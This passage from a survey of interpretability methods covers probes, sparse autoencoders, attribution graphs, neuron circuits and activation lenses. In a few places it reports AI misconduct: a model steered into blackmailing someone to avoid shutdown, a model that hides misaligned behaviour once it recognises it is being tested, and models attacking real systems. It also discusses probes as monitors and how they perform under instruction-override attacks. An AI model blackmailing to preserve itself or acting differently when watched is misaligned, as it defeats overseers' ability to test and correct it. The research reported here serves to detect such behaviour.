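
Checking the sign of the first number works perfectly in training but fails on the new pair. For each activation, sparse coding instead searches for a small set of concepts whose directions add up to it. If concept strengths can't be negative and at most two concepts are active, only concepts 1 and 3 can produce $(-1,-1)$.

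On synthetic data with up to 500 concepts, sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations of concepts, while a linear probe reached 0.83. When the researchers supplied the true concept directions, sparse coding reached about 0.97. With many more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions from data and fell behind the probe.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% and the linear probe 95.62%. Those datasets don't withhold any combinations, so they can't test the predicted failure, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. A corrigendum adds or replaces error figures for the Gemma results and corrects their highlighting, but doesn't change the paper's claims.

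Superposition also limits what a failed probe can show. Ignoring constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. By these estimates, a model with 4,096 dimensions has enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one. The information may therefore be present even if a linear probe can't recover it, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes.

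### Information that nothing uses

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions, which had received further training as assistants. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked whether such statements were true. Post-training fixed their answers, so the information was already in these models before they used it to answer.

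Activations can affect a model's output even when probes decode little from them, and the reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In middle layers, patching the activations at the objects changed the predicted count, though probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded it with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect.

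Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a direct test of use: erase the property and see whether behaviour changes. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common class. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, each removal is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

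They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

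The random control is essential because erasing as many random directions as were erased for the detailed tags already lowers accuracy by 38 points. Only the further drop from 56.5% to 12.3% is evidence about parts of speech. The start of a phrase was easy to decode (always guessing the most common class would be right 59.3% of the time), but erasing it did not lower accuracy.

Erasing a property may also erase whatever correlates with it, so as a second control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct label again and retrained the output step. Performance recovered for both kinds of part-of-speech label, which suggests that losing the property can account for the damage in those cases.

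"Unused" here means unused after that layer. Accuracy did fall when the researchers hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered part of an erased property.

### Intervening along the probe's direction

If a probe has found the direction a network uses, changing the activation along it should change the output in a predictable way. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this in Llama-2-7B using people's birth years. They took the component along the probe's direction from the run for someone born in, say, the 1980s and put it into the run for someone born in the 1920s. The model's predicted decade should then move towards the 1980s.

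The outcome depended on how they had fitted the probe. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared prediction error, while ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of prompts. Suppose a direction that the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, and an irrelevant one has variance 0.0001 and, by chance, covariance 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the irrelevant direction dominates. With the paper's values of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and $n = 8{,}000$, they become 0.19 and 0.00008.

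The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained on the outcomes of interventions. Testing on new prompts showed that the unpenalised probe was bad in Llama, but not in a small transformer that the researchers also studied. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted new data ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but swapping along its direction still had no effect on the output.

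Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one whose intervention comes closest to the predicted result. They didn't then measure the effect on fresh examples, which an analyst should do. Their swap uses the same formula as subspace patching, so it could produce the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. A failed intervention is equally open to doubt, since the network may use the property along a direction that a badly fitted probe missed.

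A probe's direction can influence behaviour even if the features most aligned with it do little. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, they ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. They then removed different parts of the activation:

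| Removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing 54 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 27% of answers. Removing 54 that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, though it changed the probe's output more.

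Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activation 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with alignment 0.3 and activation 4 adds 1.2. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the whole direction did. So the probe found something the model uses, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It is something narrower than honesty or deception, since 86 of 90 flips in one test went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell.

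The main results come from one model and one layer. A second case, a probe for code that cheats its tests, failed a preliminary check because the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal.

### The case for probes

A probe can be useful as a monitor whether or not the activations it reads cause the errors it predicts. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains a probe on the last token of a tool call to flag incorrect calls. If the probe catches enough of them, an operator can use it to stop incorrect calls before the software runs them.

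Probes also take little compute. The simplest probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) multiplies each token's activation by one weight vector and averages the results. With 4,096 numbers per activation, that takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while a second language model reading the same text needs billions. The second model is usually more accurate, so developers often use one to check what a probe has flagged (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

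Probes are also useful in research because they take little compute. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests probing every layer first, then running the more compute-intensive interventions where the probes look promising. It also reports a model in which an accurate probe did not lead to a direction that could control the behaviour. The opposite risk is that probes miss layers that matter, as this method would have skipped the most influential layers in the image models that count objects.

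A probe used as a monitor has to work under the conditions it will face. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary tool use and tested them under attack. In three models, the probes did not consistently beat simple measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the average probability of the tokens in the call. In Qwen2.5-14B, all the simple measures beat the probe when the attack was meant to override the system's instructions.

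### Which claim needs which evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations predict the property | Accuracy above the most common class on new data, with the layer chosen on other data |
| They add something to the text | A higher score than a classifier that sees all the text so far |
| The probe isn't doing the work | A simple probe that does poorly on random labels, where items recur between training and test |
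| The probe detects this property and not a correlate | Success on data where the two vary separately, including new combinations |
| The network uses the property after this layer | More harm from erasing it than from erasing as many random directions, and recovery when the label is supplied |
| The probe's direction carries the property | A swap along it that changes the output by the predicted amount, plus the checks for subspace patching |
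| Particular features explain the probe's effect on behaviour | Ablation of those features, compared with equally many others |
| The network lacks the property | More than a failed linear probe: nonlinear probes and interventions that also find nothing |
| The probe can warn of errors | A better score than cheaper signals under realistic conditions, with no causal evidence required |

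## Judging explanations built from features and neurons

A probe can only find a property that someone has already named. An analyst who wants to know what a model retrieves while completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" may not have a list of properties to test. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders supply candidates by splitting activations into features. In 2026, several researchers argued that the network's own neurons would work as well. Either way, the analyst gets a list of parts with short labels and has to decide how far to trust it.

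### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder that turns those strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat x$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps and the training loss as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0$$

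Here $\sigma$ sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the penalty for each active feature.

Suppose one dictionary rewrites an activation using 40 features with an error of 10, and another uses 60 features with an error of 8. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the losses are 18 and 20, so training favours the first dictionary. At $\lambda = 0.05$ they are 12 and 11, so training favours the second. How finely a dictionary divides an activation therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of $\lambda$.

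A transcoder has the same design as the autoencoder, but its target is the output of an MLP layer, so the error term becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat x\rVert^2$. It describes a step of computation, while the autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to chain such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

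To explain a model's output on one prompt, researchers first run the model and record its attention weights and rescaling factors. They then run a substitute that replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder and reuses the recorded values. At every layer and position, they add back the transcoder's error, so the substitute reproduces the original output on that prompt.

Fixing the attention weights makes everything between two features linear. The input to a target feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a plain sum, and each source feature $s$ contributes

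$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the vector that $s$ writes matches the pattern that activates $t$. For a feature that promotes "Austin", the sum might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "Name a capital" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dallas, directly | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Corrections | | | 0.5 |
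| Total | | | 5.0 |

After dropping the weak links and grouping similar features, the researchers draw the rest as an attribution graph. This one would indicate that the model retrieves Texas as an intermediate step, combines it with the request for a capital, and gets 12% of the push towards "Austin" from a direct association with Dallas. The graph describes only how the substitute handles a single prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed or swapped the features in the original model.

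### What the graph leaves out

The corrections have no labels, so the part of the input they supply is left unexplained. In the example, they supply a tenth of the input. When they supply half, half of the explanation is missing.

How much dictionaries miss depends on how the error is measured. Researchers often delete an activation, measure how much the loss rises, and report the share of that rise that the dictionary's reconstruction avoids. If the normal loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 12.0 and the reconstruction gives 2.5, the dictionary has recovered 95%. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is very large for a language model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Dictionaries have changed since then,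 but in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still described their approximation error as significant, with no sign of it going away.

Because the attention weights are fixed at their values from the recorded run, the graph also can't show how the model locates information in the prompt, and better reconstruction wouldn't fix this. For the prompt "Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Joe loves", a graph can show that a head moved "jam" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "jam" instead of "ale". A feature at the end of the prompt might only direct the head to Joe's food. The graph would leave that feature out, even though removing it from the real model would change the answer.

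Kamath and colleagues tried to fill the gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream. If the stream at the current position $t$ is a sum of features $z_i d_i$, and the stream at an earlier position $s$ is a sum of features $z'_j d'_j$, then, leaving out errors and constants,

$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, (W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d'_j)$$

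Each term pairs one feature at the current position with one at the earlier position. In the example, a large term might pair "the question is about Joe" with "this belongs to Joe". When applied to multiple-choice questions, among other cases, the method revealed heads attending to an option that other features had marked as correct.

The sum gets long quickly, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms for a single head. A high score also doesn't determine where the head attends, because the softmax compares it with the scores at all other positions. An analyst has to find which terms make "jam" score higher than "ale", not only which terms are large at "jam". The dictionary's errors now count twice. If the features capture 90% of what matters in the query and 90% in the key, their products account for only 81% of the score.

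### How useful feature dictionaries have been

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. They tested this on detecting harmful requests and reported in a March 2025 post on negative results that the linear probe did better. Google DeepMind also reports poor results on making models forget chosen knowledge.

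Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on autoencoder features beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods and selecting among them all by validation performance brought no consistent gain. Both studies tested whether features help to detect something already defined, so the results bear only indirectly on using features to find an unknown intermediate step.

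Feature absorption is a more direct problem for tracing lookups. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on a particular word, such as "short", because a feature for that word represents the letter instead. This lowers the loss. Representing "short" with one feature for the letter and one for the word adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, whereas a word feature whose vector already includes the letter adds only $\lambda$, with no extra error. They found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

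The same thing could happen to the Texas step. If the feature for Dallas had absorbed "is in Texas", the Texas feature would not activate, and the graph would show a direct link from Dallas to Austin. An analyst would conclude that the model had skipped a step, even though the Dallas feature carried the information about Texas.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). An automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the text. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it in any computation, and running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the network is a useful control.

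Google DeepMind's team considers autoencoders a strong tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and credits them with finding the features for known and unknown names and a model's hidden goal. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it rather than using autoencoders.

Steering results have also improved since the 2025 benchmark AxBench appeared, when autoencoders scored below even simple baselines. In each test, a model is told to write about one subject while being steered to include another concept. A language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the score 0.

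Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that the labels and settings were partly to blame. To steer with feature $f$, they set its strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add the reconstruction error back, which works out as

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dictionary's error therefore doesn't damage the text. They labelled features by comparing them with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features with little effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches. They also chose $\alpha$ separately for each feature, whereas the original benchmark had used one value for all. With these changes, features in Gemma 2 steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still less well than simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

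This is good evidence that some features control what their labels describe, but weaker evidence about dictionaries as a whole, because concepts with a good feature are more likely to be selected. Someone who needs a feature for a particular concept may not find one.

### What a label can hide

People usually label a feature or neuron based on the texts that activate it most. Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed two tests of such labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For a neuron labeled "US cities", the observational test checks whether it is active on all mentions of US cities and on nothing else. The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron to represent that concept. If so, copying the neuron's activation from a prompt about Dallas into one about Paris should change answers that depend on whether the city is American.

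"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" reports two tests of explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that mentions the named concept, and the second checks whether the neuron has a causal effect on how the model processes that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead because they leave out its weaker activations and the mentions of the concept that don't activate it.

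A label can also describe a feature's activations correctly and still mislead readers about how the model uses it. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared two features that were active when they asked a model for the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

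The two features differed in which later features they fed. The inactive-looking feature connected to features for writing hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and inhibited this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The label "green" was accurate for both features, but it left out the task in which the model uses each one.

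To see whether these connections help in general, the researchers made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one could steer the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it by

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
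|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did only slightly better than chance with the standard descriptions. Because the researchers picked features that look alike, the table doesn't show how often labels fail in ordinary use. They also present the work as preliminary, and it covers only ten groups. Still, anyone tracing a lookup has reason to check the connections before deciding which feature is responsible.

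A safety test shows why the choice of feature can matter. The researchers amplified several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Only one feature led to blackmail when amplified, and it was also the only one connected to later features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

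### The case for the network's own neurons

Explaining a model through its neurons requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error, because the neurons are already part of the model. Researchers turned to dictionaries of features mainly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which they usually attribute to superposition.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a behaviour needs. Their task was subject–verb agreement, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". In Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of prompts, kept those above a threshold, and set all the others to their average activation. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

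$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every neuron averaged. Suppose the full model scores 4, the averaged one 0 and the circuit alone 3.8, so that $F$ is 0.95. The same calculation with only the circuit averaged should give a result close to 0, which would mean that the circuit leaves little out. On 40 new pairs, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures.

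Two choices explain why this result differs from earlier work, which found neurons inferior to autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. The function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives those neurons a special status that the output's coordinates lack. Measuring the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice, replacing integrated gradients with another attribution method called RelP, closed the remaining gap.

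The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, not the whole computation, because the attention heads ran normally and averaging keeps whatever all the prompts share. Choosing between two verb forms is also easier for a fixed set of neurons than a lookup, which has to return something different for each item. Li and Subramani found that in their tasks, less than 5% of a prompt's most important neurons typically belonged to the task's shared circuit.

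Arora and colleagues also went beyond grammar, repeating the Dallas study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. But RelP, their attribution method, also holds the attention weights fixed. Using neurons instead of features therefore removes the reconstruction error but still doesn't explain why the model attends to particular positions.

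In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one job and expanded from it during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

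Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published measurements in November, all from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network picks a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token and skips the others. They found that strong activations matter most, and that a language model can write descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour. Each of the main figures depends on a choice:

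| Reported figure | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raises the loss by 2.9% | The count covers only the experts chosen for each token and leaves out one that is always on |
| About 90% of poles have one main job | How weak an activation may be before it stops counting, and how closely related two uses must be to count as one |
| Descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron is active in a passage | The comparison is with random text, not with passages on similar subjects |
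| Simulating a neuron from its description undoes 73% of the damage from removing it | It covers strong activations only, as a share of the damage that could be undone |

The 95% score comes from the least demanding of these tests. The description "sport" would be enough to separate passages about baseball from random text, even if the neuron did not respond to football. The simulation is a better test because it puts predicted activations back into the model and measures the effect.

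Cammarata discusses the second row using a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting those weak activations makes the neuron's role broader but, in Cammarata's view, still not arbitrary. Counting only strong activations in small samples raises the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures to about 97%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, the tools and the definition have all changed since then, so the two percentages don't measure how much cleaner networks have become.

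Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small is also debatable, for the reason Bushnaq gave about autoencoders. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove, and the other 0.3 shrinks in proportion to training compute to the power −0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which would make the pruned model perform like one trained with about a third of the compute. These numbers are invented, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, but the example shows that calling the rise "modest" requires a standard of comparison.

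### Criticism of the neuron claims

inneratom-ai took the same 2.9% limit and applied it to 23 open models, because Goodfire's sparsity figures came from only one. Goodfire's model needed 320 of the 4,096 neurons in its chosen experts, or 7.8%. Dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, needed far more. The share was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. It fell with size in all four dense families, but since the models grew faster than the share fell, the number of neurons per token rose. Sparsity in percentage terms can improve while the explanation an analyst has to read gets longer.

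Others questioned the choice of texts on which neuron-based explanations were tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that safety researchers mostly want explanations for unexpected behaviour, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Patterns learned from the prompt would be a particularly good test for lookups, because the items have no stored meaning for a neuron to match.

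*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review, quotes three established researchers, who reacted coolly. Chris Potts, who had worked on the 2023 tests of neuron explanations, regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since one could label nearly every neuron in a network and still not know how they work together. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

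In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps, expecting compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has a much greater need to compress information, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, an analyst could read what a neuron does and still find its input hard to untangle, because the pattern that activates the neuron, which in a fact lookup is the address, is compressed together with other information in the stream.

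### Why two laboratories changed course

For several years, the long-term aim of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic was to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how these parts produce its behaviour, but both teams have since moved away from that aim.

Google DeepMind announced its change of approach in December 2025 and gave disappointing progress as one of the reasons. Its team mentions the dictionaries' errors and the ability of later components to make up for an ablation. Another difficulty is that modern models act over many turns, with tools and long written reasoning, while the methods mostly explain a single step. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures success by performance on a task instead of by reconstruction error. It doesn't argue that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer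 networks, and calls this one bet among several.

Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. The researchers did not have to explain how the model recognises a test or which signals in the prompt it uses.

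Anthropic followed a year later, citing urgency more than disappointment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, which often depends on knowing what a model represented when it acted.

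Work on dictionaries continued after the change of aim. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced an autoencoder that works on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Its features might help an investigator find the turn in which an agent's behaviour changed. But averaging removes the order of the tokens, so tracing a lookup within that turn would still require the activations at single positions.

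## Translating internal states into words

A feature label describes one small part of an activation, but analysts often want to know what the whole activation represents. Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so any evidence that the model identified the animal first has to come from its activations. Several methods describe activations in words, producing anything from lists of single tokens to whole paragraphs. Richer descriptions also leave more room for claims that the activation doesn't support.

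### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works badly when a middle layer stores information in a different format from the last layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for this by measuring how a small change at a middle layer affects the network's final vectors.

A change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final vector at that position and at later positions $t'$. For small changes, the shift is roughly a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, times the change. The researchers average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts, then apply it to an activation:

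$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling. If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

In a made-up network with two-dimensional activations, the output row for "spider" is $(1,0)$, the row for "the" is $(0,1)$, and a middle-layer activation $h_\ell$ is $(0,2)$. The logit lens scores "spider" at 0 and "the" at 2. If later layers usually move the second number into the first position, then $J_\ell h_\ell = (2,0)$, and the Jacobian lens scores "spider" at 2 and "the" at 0 (ignoring the rescaling).

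The averaging matters because a single prompt uses a concept in one particular way. In the question about legs, the representation of a spider pushes the model towards "8". Across many contexts, such specific effects tend to average out, leaving a general tendency to write "spider" at some point. The tuned lens, an earlier method, instead trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On a question with "Mars" as the middle step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

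On the prompt about legs, "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers. To test whether the answer depended on it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". If $V$ has these two vectors as its columns, $c$ holds the coordinates and $\sigma$ swaps them, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the "spider" vector didn't work only because it contained some of "8". The lens can also show longer chains. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order in Opus 4.5.

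A word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the researchers asked. Swapping it for "French" changed the famous author Claude named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. A word's absence from the readout also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Claude could break lines at the right width while no numbers appeared in the readout, although numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the line's length.

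The lens has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a suitable token may not appear. It also doesn't show how words relate, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. An analyst can check for a missing word by building a probe from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues did this for known middle steps and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that a few lens vectors could express accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest.

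The original lens gives every source position equal weight, though some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in its October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, sorts each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ to each cluster. It then combines them with learned weights, $\sum_c w_c J_{\ell,c}$, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Suppose three clusters of equal size give 2, 2 and 20 for one entry of the matrix, and the 20 is noise. Dropping the noisy cluster changes the average from 8 to 2.

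The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and calculates derivatives with a method from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which reports fewer incoherent tokens in early layers. The lens is still one matrix per layer. Anthropic says J++ finds hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but presents the work as preliminary.

Results from other models are mixed. In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues on the original paper, Neel Nanda reproduced some of its findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did not reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. Anyone using the J-lens on a new model should first test it on prompts whose intermediate steps are known.

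### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can produce whole phrases. The analyst inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue. This prompt might be "river: river; chair: chair; ?:", with the activation from the question about legs in place of the question mark. If that activation mainly represents a spider, the model may write "spider".

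The second prompt can supply the answer. If it lists animals, the model will probably name an animal whatever the analyst inserts. Inserting activations from unrelated prompts shows how often this happens. The model also keeps computing after the insertion. If the second prompt asks how many legs "?" has, the model may work out "8" there even if it had not yet done so in the original run. To test whether the reported concept mattered at that point in the original run, the analyst can intervene there, for example by swapping "spider" for "ant".

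A failure to read something out is also hard to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models without special training performed near chance when asked to classify activations, but they attributed this to the prompt format rather than to a basic inability.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model with extra training in answering questions about activations. The analyst writes a question next to some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds an activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at each placeholder:

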